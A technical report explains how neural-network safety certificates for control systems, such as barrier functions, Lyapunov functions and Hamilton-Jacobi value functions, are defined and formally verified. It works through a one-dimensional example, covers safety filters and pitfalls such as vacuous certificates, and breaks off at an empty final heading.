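# Formal verification of neural network safety certificates for control systems

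## Controllers, safety and certificates

A control system regulates something physical, such as an aircraft, a robot or a power grid, by measuring its condition and choosing an action in response. Engineers increasingly use neural networks to compute that action, but a network that performs well in tests can still fail in untested situations. One way to address this problem is a safety certificate, a function that assigns a number to every condition the system can be in. If those numbers satisfy certain inequalities everywhere, the system provably stays out of danger. The certificate is now often a neural network as well, and training tends to make the inequalities hold for most conditions without guaranteeing that they hold for all. Formal verification uses software to check by mathematical proof whether they do.

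### The system and its controller

The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a car approaching a wall, position and speed are enough. The *control input* u is what the controller chooses, such as the car's acceleration, within the limits of the machinery. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes. In discrete time, where the controller acts at regular intervals, the rule is x⁺ = f(x, u), where x⁺ is the state one step later. In continuous time it is a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate of change of x. The laws of motion are usually written in continuous time, but computers work in discrete steps. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that engineers often get a discrete model by integrating the continuous one over the controller's update period.

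A controller π turns each state into an action, u = π(x). The system and its controller together form the *closed loop*, in which each state x determines the next state, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). Safety is a property of the closed loop, so the same aircraft may be safe under one controller and unsafe under another.

A *state constraint*, c(x) ≤ 0, defines what counts as dangerous, and the state x must satisfy it at all times. If two aircraft in formation must never come within 30 metres of each other, c(x) is 30 minus the distance between them. A system that satisfies the constraint now may still violate it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but it cannot brake in time. If the brakes can reduce the speed by at most one unit per unit of time, a car at distance d from the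 wall can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2d). The states from which the system can be kept safe are therefore usually only a subset of those that satisfy the constraint.

A system whose state is a single number is small enough to check by hand:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, for x in [−2, 2], with c(x) = |x| − 1.5.

The state has to stay between −1.5 and 1.5. With no control (u = 0), it moves 20 percent further from zero at every step, so a controller has to push it back toward zero.

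In this example, small neural networks control the pushing. A network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and constants. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, which equals 3 until x reaches 0.5 and rises with slope 2 from there. The output of a ReLU network always consists of linear pieces like these, however many units it has.

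The example uses two controllers. The one-sided controller, u = −0.4·ReLU(x), acts only when x is positive. Under this controller, a positive x shrinks towards zero (x⁺ = 0.8x) and a negative x moves away from zero (x⁺ = 1.2x). The two-sided controller, u = −0.4·(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), is −0.4x written with ReLUs, so it gives x⁺ = 0.8x everywhere.

### From simulated runs to certificates

Testing a controller by simulating it from many starting states can miss violations that occur after the runs end. For example, a 20-step simulation of the one-sided controller from x = −0.01 ends near −0.38, well inside the limits, but the state violates them at step 28. Making the runs longer doesn't eliminate the problem. Every tenfold reduction in the starting distance from zero delays the violation by about thirteen steps, so for any fixed run length, some starting states lead to violations after the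 run ends.

Simulation also leaves some starting states untested. In the example, half of these fail, so a tester would soon find one. In larger systems, even a million successful simulations can miss every violating state. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that these states become extremely sparse as the number of state variables grows.

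A certificate V makes it possible to prove safety over infinite time without computing trajectories. The *certified set* is the set of states where V(x) ≤ 0. Suppose that every state in this set meets the state constraint, and that one step of the closed loop from any state in the set leads to another state in the set. (The next section gives the exact conditions.) By induction, a system that starts in the set then stays in it and meets the constraint at every step. In continuous time, the derivative of V along the motion replaces the one-step change V(x⁺) − V(x). *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes certificates as reducing properties of trajectories to inequalities over the state space.

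A certificate removes the need to check infinitely many time steps, but its inequalities must still hold at each of infinitely many states. Nearly all the difficulty in the field comes from that requirement.

For the example, take V(x) = |x| − 1, which a ReLU network with two hidden units can represent as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1. Its certified set is the interval from −1 to 1, which lies inside the permitted interval from −1.5 to 1.5. Whether the system stays in the certified set depends on the controller, so the same V can be a valid certificate for one closed loop but not for another.

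Many papers reverse the sign and describe the safe states by h(x) ≥ 0. Setting V = −h turns one convention into the other.

### Where certificates come from

The oldest certificates concern stability, meaning that a system settles at a target state. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced them in an 1892 thesis on the stability of motion. A Lyapunov function W behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves. Under the two-sided controller, W(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function because each step multiplies it by 0.8. Because W decreases, the system cannot leave the set where W is below any fixed level. Every Lyapunov function therefore yields a family of safety certificates, as Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) observe in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*.

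This condition is stronger than safety alone requires. A drone that must stay inside a fence need not move towards the middle of the fenced area. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the weaker requirement to the mathematician Nagumo, who in the 1940s worked out when a system stays in a given set. In the notation used here, V must not be increasing at any point of the boundary V(x) = 0, provided that its gradient does not vanish there, but V may increase inside the set. Others rediscovered the result around 1970, and in the 2000s it reappeared under a new name in work on verifying hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches of mode.

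*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced the term "barrier certificate" for a function that is positive on the unsafe states, zero or negative on the starting states, and never increasing along the system's trajectories where it equals zero. A trajectory from a starting state therefore cannot cross the zero level, as it would have to do to reach an unsafe state. Most other methods at the time had to compute or approximate the set of all reachable states, which is hard for nonlinear systems. A later paper with George Pappas, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, extended the idea to random disturbances, where the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Control barrier functions, which Ames and colleagues survey, apply the idea to systems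 whose controller has not yet been chosen. They require only that some allowed control keeps the system in a safe set.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin formulated for continuous games in 2005, defines the certificate directly as a value function. For a fixed controller, the value of a state is the largest value that c takes along the trajectory starting there. If that value is at most zero, the system never breaks the constraint. Under the two-sided controller, c is largest at the start of the trajectory, so the value function is |x| − 1.5 and certifies the whole permitted interval. V(x) = |x| − 1 is more cautious, since it certifies only the states between −1 and 1 and leaves out others that are equally safe. Under the one-sided controller, every negative state has a positive value, even if the state is very close to zero.

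### Why certificates became neural networks

Defining a certificate is easier than finding one. Prajna and Jadbabaie searched among polynomials using sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. This works for systems with polynomial dynamics, and the computation required grows steeply with the degree. Hamilton-Jacobi methods traditionally solve for the value function on a grid. With 100 grid points for each state variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and a system with six needs a trillion.

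Neural networks avoid both the grid and the restriction to polynomials. Dawson and colleagues also argue that networks can be smaller. A polynomial of degree six in ten variables can have 8,008 terms, whereas the first layer of a network with ten inputs and 64 units has 640 weights. This comparison somewhat favors networks because it leaves out the later layers, and a small number of weights is no evidence that any network of that size is a valid certificate. But the difference in size helps explain why people working on systems with many variables turned to networks.

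The choice of activation function depends on whether the system is modelled in continuous or discrete time. Most continuous-time theory assumes that a certificate is differentiable everywhere, which favours smooth activations such as tanh over ReLU. In discrete time, continuity is enough, so a function such as |x| − 1 can be used even though it has no derivative at zero.

To train a certificate, a program samples states at random, measures how much the network violates the inequalities at each one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total violation. Dawson and colleagues train a Lyapunov-type certificate on 10,000 states of an inverted pendulum, a system with two state variables, and the resulting controller stabilises the pendulum. But 10,000 states are only as many as the points of a 100 by 100 grid, so there are gaps between them. Dawson and colleagues state that even zero error on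 the training sample is only statistical evidence that the certificate is valid. Sampling more states after training also provides only statistical evidence. Cao and colleagues use sampled states to reject bad candidates quickly, but still treat every inequality as unproved for the candidates that remain.

The error is not always a matter of small gaps, either. The exact value function satisfies V(x) = max{c(x), V(x⁺)}: the worst from now on is either the present value or the worst from the next step on. Training a network on this equation directly often fails to converge, so researchers commonly use a discounted version that gives later steps less weight,

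V(x) = (1 − γ)·c(x) + γ·max{c(x), V(x⁺)}, with γ below 1.

Yang and colleagues point out that even a perfect solution of the discounted equation can certify too many states. The one-sided controller is an example. With γ = 0.8, and with the dynamics continuing beyond −2, the solution for negative x is 5|x| − 1.5. This is negative for every x between −0.3 and 0, so the function certifies all of those states, even though they all lead to a violation. This happens because discounting reduces the effect of violations far in the future. Something similar happened in practice on a two-variable system, where Yang and colleagues' network certified a set larger than the set of safe states after its first stage of training.

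A trained network is thus a candidate, to be proved or refuted. Some methods feed the refutations back into training.

### Safety filters

Certificates are also useful while a system is running. Many machines have a main controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, such as a very large neural network or a human pilot. A *safety filter* sits between this controller and the machine. In the version Yang and colleagues describe, the filter predicts the next state under the proposed action. If that state is in the certified set, the filter allows the action; otherwise, it applies the action of a backup controller for which the certificate holds. Either way, the next state is in the certified set, so the same reasoning applies at the following step.

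Suppose the two-sided controller in the example is the backup, and the main controller proposes u = 0 at x = 0.9. The next state would be 1.08, where V is positive (0.08), so the filter substitutes the backup's action, −0.36, and the system moves to 0.72 instead. Another design, common with control barrier functions, makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the system in the set. Here that would be u = −0.08, which brings the state to exactly 1.

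With a safety filter, engineers don't have to verify the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the filter's guarantee holds whatever the main controller does, so engineers can replace or retrain it without repeating the safety proof. The drawback is that the filter can be too cautious. The state 1.08 was harmless, since the two-sided controller would have brought the system back from there without breaking the constraint, but the certificate did not cover it. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies a related limitation of filters that test whether a backup manoeuvre can still rescue the system. Because these filters judge the main controller only through that manoeuvre, they can block an action that is safe given what the main controller would do next.

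Some aircraft already use filters of this general kind. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That system switches completely to its recovery manoeuvre. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a smoother filter on a modified F-16. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's in proportions that shift as the aircraft nears a limit. Over five flights and fourteen scenarios, it held the limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when pilots deliberately tried to break them. This is good evidence that filtering is practical on a real aircraft, but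 not evidence about neural certificates, because the filter computed its safe set by simulating the backup manoeuvre forward from the current state.

A filter that uses a neural certificate can guarantee safety only if the certificate is valid. This example keeps the same V and filter but uses the one-sided controller as the backup. At x = −0.9 the main controller again proposes u = 0, which would lead to −1.08. The filter correctly detects that this state is outside the certified set and switches to the backup. For negative x the backup's action is also 0, so the system moves to −1.08 anyway.

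## The properties a certificate must have

At x = −0.9, the safety filter switched to a backup controller that could not keep the system in the certified set. Checking whether the certificate V(x) = |x| − 1 and that controller met two conditions would have exposed the problem before the filter ran. Most certificates in the literature meet these two conditions in particular ways.

### Two conditions for safety

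In discrete time, V is a valid certificate for the closed loop x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) if two implications hold at every state x:

- *Constraint satisfaction*: if V(x) ≤ 0, then c(x) ≤ 0.
- *Forward invariance*: if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(x⁺) ≤ 0.

Safety for all time follows by induction. If V(x_t) ≤ 0 at some step t, forward invariance gives V(x_{t+1}) ≤ 0. A system that starts with V(x₀) ≤ 0 therefore has V(x_t) ≤ 0 at every step, and constraint satisfaction then gives c(x_t) ≤ 0.

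Neither condition is enough alone. Under the two-sided controller, which gives x⁺ = 0.8x, the function |x| − 1.8 satisfies forward invariance, but its certified set contains x = 1.6, which violates the state constraint |x| ≤ 1.5. The function V(x) = |x| − 1 satisfies the constraint condition under both controllers, but forward invariance only under the two-sided one, where |x| ≤ 1 gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.8 and so V(x⁺) ≤ −0.2. Under the one-sided controller, x = −0.9 is a counterexample because the state moves to −1.08 and V rises from −0.1 to 0.08.

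The one-sided controller's counterexamples are the states from −1 to about −0.83, a twelfth of the certified set. States between −0.83 and 0 pass the one-step test, but the system eventually violates the constraint if it starts from any of them. The share of states that fail the test is therefore a poor guide to the share that are unsafe. A different certificate, V(x) = max(x − 1, −x), certifies the interval from 0 to 1, where the one-sided controller does work.

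A counterexample to forward invariance does not prove that the system is unsafe, either. Suppose the certified set is the interval from 0.9 to 1 and the two-sided controller is in charge. The system leaves the set when it moves from 0.9 to 0.72, but it remains safe. This example shows that the two conditions, which Yang and colleagues describe as necessary and sufficient, are not necessary for every set of safe states. They are necessary for the largest such set, because a safe state always leads to another safe state.

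### The value function and its equation

The Hamilton-Jacobi value function describes that largest set. In symbols, for a fixed controller, it is

V*(x) = max c(x_t) over all steps t ≥ 0, starting from x₀ = x,

with the least upper bound in place of the maximum if c approaches a value without reaching it. Both conditions follow quickly. The state x is itself on the trajectory, so c(x) ≤ V*(x). The trajectory from x⁺ is the trajectory from x without its first state, so V*(x⁺) ≤ V*(x). If V*(x) is at most zero, then so are c(x) and V*(x⁺). Every other valid certified set for the same controller lies inside the set where V*(x) ≤ 0.

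A safety certificate does not need to satisfy the value function's defining equation, V(x) = max{c(x), V(x⁺)}. Yang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to verify that a trained network satisfies this equation, because a network approximates the solution and the smallest error breaks an equality. Under the two-sided controller, V(x) = |x| − 1 is a valid certificate, even though at x = 0.9 the left side of the equation is −0.1 and the right side is −0.28. The two implications still hold despite errors of this kind as long as V keeps the right sign.

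A proof of the two implications makes only the sign of V(x) reliable. With the exact value function, V*(x) = −0.6 means that c never rises above −0.6, so the magnitude measures how close the system will come to danger. The magnitude of V(x) has no such meaning, because multiplying a certificate by 100 changes every value but not the certified set or the proof.

### Barrier functions in continuous time

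A continuous-time system has no next state, so the conditions use the rate at which V changes along the system's trajectories, V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)), where ∇V is the gradient of V. A ReLU network has kinks where the gradient does not exist, and a verifier has to handle these separately. The constraint satisfaction condition is unchanged. By Nagumo's theorem, forward invariance requires V̇ ≤ 0 wherever V = 0, provided the gradient does not vanish there.

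Without the proviso, the inequality can hold even though the system leaves the certified set. For example, the system ẋ = 1 moves to the right at constant speed. With V(x) = x³, the certified set is every x ≤ 0. At its only boundary point, x = 0, V̇ = 3x² = 0, so the inequality holds, but the system moves through zero and out of the set. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of the main theorem on control barrier functions left out the proviso, although its proof relied on it. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes the proviso in the definition. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) does not need it because it requires V̇ < 0 wherever V = 0, and a zero gradient would make V̇ zero.

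A condition on the boundary alone is awkward for a neural network. The boundary is infinitely thin, its position depends on the weights, and random samples almost never land on it. Edwards and colleagues train on states in a narrow band around it. The more common *barrier condition* extends the requirement to a whole region:

V̇(x) ≤ −α·V(x), for some constant α > 0.

Inside the certified set V is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and V may rise. The permitted rate of increase falls to zero as V approaches zero. Ames and colleagues allow a more general, strictly increasing function of V in place of αV.

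The proof differentiates e^{αt}·V(x(t)) along a trajectory. The derivative is e^{αt}(V̇ + αV), which the barrier condition makes zero or negative. Hence V(x(t)) ≤ e^{−αt}·V(x(0)), and if V starts at or below zero, it stays there. This argument needs the condition to hold slightly outside the certified set as well as inside. Since V is positive outside the set, the condition also forces V to fall there, so the system moves back toward the set. Ames and colleagues stress the practical value of this, since noise and modelling errors can push a real machine out of a set that its model would never leave. The tutorial by Li and colleagues on the verifier α,β-CROWN checks the condition only inside the certified set. That is enough to prove invariance if the gradient of V does not vanish on the boundary, but it does not prove that the system moves back toward the set after being pushed out.

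A continuous-time analogue of the running example is ẋ = 0.2x + u, with V(x) = x² − 1. The two-sided controller, u = −0.4x, gives V̇ = −0.4x², which is never positive, so V satisfies the condition throughout the certified set. The one-sided controller does nothing when x is negative, so V̇ = 0.4x² there. With α = 2, the state x = −0.9 satisfies the condition, because V rises at a rate of 0.324 and the maximum permitted rate is 0.38. The condition fails between about x = −0.91 and x = −1. A larger α shrinks this interval but cannot remove it, since at x = −1 the permitted rate is zero for every α and V̇ is 0.4.

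### "This controller is safe" and "some controller is safe"

For a control barrier function, at least one allowed control at each state has to meet the barrier condition. If U is the set of allowed controls, this means

min over u in U of ∇V(x)·f(x, u) ≤ −α·V(x).

Papers that describe the safe states by h(x) ≥ 0 use a maximum here instead. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen et al., 2025) combines this condition with satisfaction of the state constraint in one formula. In this report's notation, every state that meets the constraint must either lie outside the certified set or satisfy the inequality above, and every state that violates it must have V(x) > 0.

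In many machines, the control enters the dynamics linearly, as in ẋ = a(x) + B(x)u, so the quantity to minimise over u is linear. If U is a polytope, a region with flat sides such as a box, this quantity reaches its minimum at one of the corners. The tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore compares only the corners instead of searching all of U, which usually contains infinitely many controls. Two inputs with separate upper and lower limits give four corners, and ten give 1,024. With separate limits, one can also find the minimum without comparing corners, by choosing for each input the limit that makes its own term smaller.

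Suppose that in ẋ = 0.2x + u the control must lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and again V(x) = x² − 1. At x = 1, V̇ is 1 at one corner and −0.2 at the other, so the condition holds there because the second value is negative. If the limits are −0.1 and 0.1, the values are 0.6 and 0.2, and no control between the corners gives a lower one. The actuator is then too weak to hold the system at x = 1, and the certified set has to shrink to |x| ≤ 0.5. In discrete time, checking only the corners is generally not enough, because V(x⁺) is usually not linear in u even when x⁺ is, so the best control may lie between them.

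Proving that V is a control barrier function shows that a safe control exists at each state, but not that a particular controller outputs one. In the discrete example, any control from 0.08 to 2.08 at x = −0.9 keeps the next state between −1 and 1, but the one-sided controller outputs 0. So V(x) = |x| − 1 passes the test that some safe control exists at this state, even though the actual controller fails there.

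A controller has to choose safe controls while the system runs. *Safe Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) shows that if the controller always chooses from the controls that meet the condition, and its output changes at a limited rate as the state changes (local Lipschitz continuity), then V is an ordinary barrier function for the closed loop. A safety filter can choose these controls by solving a small optimisation problem at each moment.

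Edwards and colleagues take the other route, training a controller together with its certificate and verifying the resulting closed loop. One reason is that they use SMT solvers, programs that decide whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be satisfied, and these scale poorly on questions of the form "for every state, is there a control such that …". They do not consider either route better in general. The appropriate choice depends on what will run on the machine. If a trained network will drive it directly, only a proof about that network's closed loop is relevant.

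Value functions also come in both forms. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) sets out a form in which the control is chosen to keep the system safe and the disturbance is chosen to make it unsafe. The resulting set contains every state from which the control can keep the system safe over a given period, even under the worst disturbance.

### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

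Stability concerns a target state x*, which must be an equilibrium: once there, the closed loop stays there. A Lyapunov function W satisfies three conditions:

- W(x*) = 0.
- W(x) > 0 at every other state.
- W(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·W(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.

After t steps, W is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it tends to zero. In continuous time, the third condition becomes Ẇ ≤ −κW. For the two-sided controller, W(x) = |x| works with κ = 0.2.

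These conditions can hold near the target and fail further away, so a proof must also establish where they hold. The *region of attraction* is the set of all states from which the system converges to x*. Edwards and colleagues distinguish proving that some region of attraction exists from proving that the system converges from a particular set of starting states. A Lyapunov function valid near the target proves the first, but doesn't give the region's size. The second requires a level ρ such that the set {W ≤ ρ} contains all the starting states and the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout it.

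Verifiers typically work on boxes, in which each state variable ranges over an interval, whereas the shape of {W < ρ} depends on a neural network. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore fix a box B around the target and certify the part of {W < ρ} that lies inside it. Their condition is:

if x is in B and W(x) < ρ, then W(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·W(x) and x⁺ is in B.

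The proof resembles the one for safety. From a state in the certified part, the next state has W(x⁺) < ρ and lies in B, so it is in the certified part too. The same argument applies at every step, and W tends to zero. W is continuous and, within the box, equals zero only at x*, so the state tends to x*.

The requirement that x⁺ stay in B is essential in discrete time because the state can jump. For example, a neural network W might rise from 0 at the target to 1 at the edges of the box [−1, 1], then fall to 0.2 at x = 2. A step from x = 0.9 to x = 2 might then lower W from 0.9 to 0.2. This step satisfies the decrease condition, although the system has left the region where the conditions were checked. Yang, Dai and colleagues criticise earlier methods for checking the decrease over the whole box and then certifying the largest level set that fits inside it, which does not guarantee invariance.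 The same procedure is sound in continuous time because the trajectory cannot jump over the edge.

The older procedure also certifies a smaller region. In an example from the same paper, the closed loop multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9 at each step, and W is the squared distance from the target. Every state in the square [−1, 1]² converges without leaving the square, so the new condition certifies all of it. The older procedure certifies only the largest level set inside the square, a disc that covers 79 percent of the area. The uncertified share grows with the number of state variables. With six variables and the same dynamics, the corresponding ball would fill only 8 percent of the box.

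Convergence does not imply safety. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) points out that the Lyapunov conditions alone allow a system to stray far before it settles, and that the invariant set inside the region of attraction confines it. Every state in that set must also satisfy the state constraint. With W(x) = |x|, the two-sided controller brings every state with |x| < 1.8 to zero, including x = 1.6, which already violates the constraint. A Lyapunov function W yields a safety certificate V = W − ρ only if every state with W(x) ≤ ρ satisfies c(x) ≤ 0.

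### Why proofs often exclude the target

The decrease condition is hardest to prove near x*, where both sides of the inequality and the margin between them approach zero. Any looseness in a verifier's estimates can then exceed the margin, no matter how small a region it checks.

For some networks, the condition near the target is false. Yang, Dai and colleagues build W from two terms, the absolute difference between a network's outputs at x and at x*, and a weighted distance from x to x*. This makes W zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so the first two Lyapunov conditions need no checking. However, the continuous-time condition needs a gradient, which is undefined at the kinks that absolute values create. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a smooth network whose output lies between 0 and 1 but is not guaranteed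 to be exactly zero at the target. Where such a W has its minimum, its gradient is zero, so Ẇ is also zero and the required strict decrease fails, however long the network is trained.

They leave out a small set around the target and prove two things about the rest. For levels c₁ < c₂, W must decrease at every state in the box where c₁ ≤ W(x) ≤ c₂. On any part of the box's edge where W(x) ≤ c₂, the motion must point inward. A system that starts in {W ≤ c₂} then never leaves it, enters {W ≤ c₁} in finite time, and stays there. This doesn't prove exact convergence to the target, but arrival in a small set around it is usually enough for an engineer. Some earlier work instead cut a small rectangle out of the box, which gives no comparable guarantee because the system could enter the rectangle and leave by another side.

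The gap between the levels can be tiny if only invariance has to be proved. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the same researchers proved invariance of the set {W ≤ 0.2} by checking a band only 0.00001 wide in W. That proof shows that the quadrotor stays in the set, but not that it approaches the target.

Excluding a neighbourhood of the target x* from the check can also hide a mistake at x* itself. If the controller does not output exactly the control that holds the system at x*, then x* is not an equilibrium and the system cannot settle there. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that two earlier continuous-time methods had this flaw, which made their claims of convergence unsound. Subtracting the network's output at x* from its output everywhere, then adding the required control, guarantees that x* is an equilibrium.

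Some tasks, such as following a moving reference, have no fixed target. *Contraction* covers these by comparing trajectories with each other. Each step must bring any two states closer under some distance d, so that d(x⁺, y⁺) ≤ λ·d(x, y) with λ < 1. The two-sided controller contracts ordinary distance with λ = 0.8. The classical test uses derivatives of the dynamics, which a ReLU controller does not have everywhere. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Li, Zhong et al., 2025) shows that for continuous dynamics, comparing each state with its near neighbours is enough. This avoids derivatives but doubles the number of variables. The test applies only on a set already known to be forward invariant, so invariance must be proved separately.

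### How the certificates compare

| Function | Main condition | Control | State constraint | What a proof gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | V(x) = max{c(x), V(x⁺)}, for the largest c along the trajectory | One fixed controller (other versions use the best control) | Built in | Safety from the largest possible set |
| Barrier function | V̇ ≤ −αV | One fixed controller | Separate check | The system stays in the certified set |
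| Control barrier function | min over u of V̇ ≤ −αV | Some allowed control at each state | Separate check | A suitable controller can keep the system in the certified set |
| Lyapunov function | W(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)W(x) | One fixed controller | Separate check | Convergence to the target from the certified region |

The main practical difference is how freely the system may move inside the certified set. Under a Lyapunov function, the system can never return to a higher level of W, which is more than safety requires. Similarly, the exact value function satisfies V*(x⁺) ≤ V*(x) at every state. A safety filter that enforced this inequality at all times would stop the system from moving closer to the boundary, even from a state far from it. The barrier condition permits such movement and restricts it only gradually.

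*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the value function and the barrier function into one function that keeps the largest safe set of the first and permits the movement allowed by the second. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) explains that the combined function does this by giving later moments exponentially greater weight. Positive weights cannot change whether the worst value is above or below zero, so the safe set over a given period stays the same. The ordinary value function is the special case without the extra weight. Computing the combined function on a grid takes as much computation as computing the ordinary value function.

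### Certificates that pass and prove little

If V(x) = 1 at every state, both safety conditions hold vacuously, because each begins "if V(x) ≤ 0", which is never true. A verifier will correctly report success, but the certified set is empty. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) excludes this case by assuming that the safe set is non-empty, but nothing guarantees this during training. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) warn that training can satisfy the Lyapunov condition trivially by making the function so large that almost no state lies below ρ. They add a term to the training objective to encourage a large region.

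The better safeguard is to specify in advance the set X₀ of starting states that the certificate must cover, and to also require V(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀. V = 1 fails this condition. The barrier certificates of Prajna and Jadbabaie included it from the start.

A certified set can be nonempty and still useless. Under the one-sided controller, V(x) = |x| is a valid certificate, but its certified set contains only x = 0. The system stays there if nothing disturbs it, but a displacement to −0.0001 eventually leads to a violation. The definition in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* also excludes this example, because it forbids isolated points. Under the two-sided controller, however, an interval one millionth wide around zero would satisfy that definition and still be too small to be useful.

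Any claim of verification should therefore report the size of the certified set relative to a sensible reference. The share of the box that the set fills can mislead, because the box may include many states that no controller could keep safe. For a cart balancing a pole, Li, Zhong and colleagues found a region of attraction that filled less than 1 percent of the final training box, yet it was more than 330 times as large as the best earlier result. Where the exact value function is available, the largest safe set is a fairer reference. In the running example, V(x) = |x| − 1 certifies two thirds of that set.

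A false certificate can also pass when the two conditions are checked only on the box [−1.2, 1.2]. For example, if V(x) = −1 everywhere, every state is in the certified set. Every state in the box meets |x| ≤ 1.5, so constraint satisfaction holds there. V is also −1 at every next state, so forward invariance appears to hold. But under the one-sided controller, the system goes from −1 to −1.2, then −1.44, then −1.73, which breaks the constraint. The induction fails at the second step, when the state leaves the box and the checked conditions no longer apply.

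As in the Lyapunov case, the remedy is to require that whenever x is in the box and V(x) ≤ 0, the next state x⁺ is also in the box. Here x = −1.2 fails that test. In continuous time, the motion must not point outward anywhere on the edge of the box where V(x) ≤ 0, which requires one check on each of the 2n faces of a box with n state variables. If V is positive on the whole edge, a continuous trajectory cannot leave the certified set through the edge, so the face checks are unnecessary. A discrete-time system still needs the test on x⁺.

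A certificate for reaching a goal can leave a similar gap inside the box. Edwards and colleagues define a "reach while avoid" certificate, which requires V to fall at some minimum rate throughout the certified set except in the goal region. V cannot keep falling at that rate on a bounded set, so the system must reach the goal, and it avoids the unsafe states on the way. But the certificate does not constrain the motion inside the goal region, so the system can pass through and then enter the unsafe set with every condition satisfied. Engineers who want the system to remain safe after it arrives need a second certificate showing that it stays near the goal.

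## How the properties become a question a verifier can answer

Forward invariance is a statement of the form "if …, then …" that involves the certificate, the controller and the dynamics. Neural network verifiers handle a simpler problem. They take one network, a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, and try to determine whether any of the inputs produces an output outside the permitted set. This question is called a *verification query*, and each condition on a certificate has to be rewritten as one.

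### Joining the functions into one network

The rewriting starts from a *computation graph*, in which each node performs one elementary operation, such as an addition or a ReLU, and passes the result on. Trained networks and most formulas for dynamics are already computation graphs, so they can be connected. The state x goes into the controller, x and the controller's output go into the dynamics, and the resulting x⁺ goes into a second copy of V. Yang and colleagues have the joined function output V(x) and c(x) for constraint satisfaction, and V(x) and V(x⁺) for forward invariance.

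The graph for the running example is small enough to write out. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), so that x = a − b and V(x) = a + b − 1. The one-sided controller outputs −0.4a, which gives

x⁺ = 1.2(a − b) − 0.4a = 0.8a − 1.2b.

Applying V to this next state takes two more ReLU units:

V(x⁺) = ReLU(0.8a − 1.2b) + ReLU(1.2b − 0.8a) − 1.

The result is a network with one input, four ReLU units and two outputs. For the two-sided controller, 1.2b becomes 0.8b and nothing else changes.

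### Searching for a forbidden pair

Forward invariance fails at a state exactly when V(x) ≤ 0 and V(x⁺) > 0. The query for the box [−2, 2] is therefore:

Is there an x with −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, V(x) ≤ 0 and V(x⁺) > 0?

If we plot V(x) horizontally and V(x⁺) vertically, the forbidden pairs fill the upper left quarter of the plane. Under the two-sided controller, the pair is (|x| − 1, 0.8|x| − 1). As |x| grows from 0 to 2, this point moves up a straight line from (−1, −1) to (1, 0.6). The line crosses V(x) = 0 at V(x⁺) = −0.2, so it never enters the forbidden quarter, and the property holds.

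Under the one-sided controller, positive states give the same line, but negative states give (|x| − 1, 1.2|x| − 1). This second line passes through the forbidden quarter from x = −1 to about −0.83, and these states are the counterexamples already found.

The query for constraint satisfaction involves neither the controller nor the dynamics. Its outputs are V(x) = |x| − 1 and c(x) = |x| − 1.5. Since c(x) is always 0.5 less than V(x), c(x) cannot be positive when V(x) ≤ 0. Checking that the next state stays in the box requires x⁺ as another output, and the forbidden combinations are V(x) ≤ 0 with either x⁺ > 2 or x⁺ < −2.

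### Either-or conditions over a box

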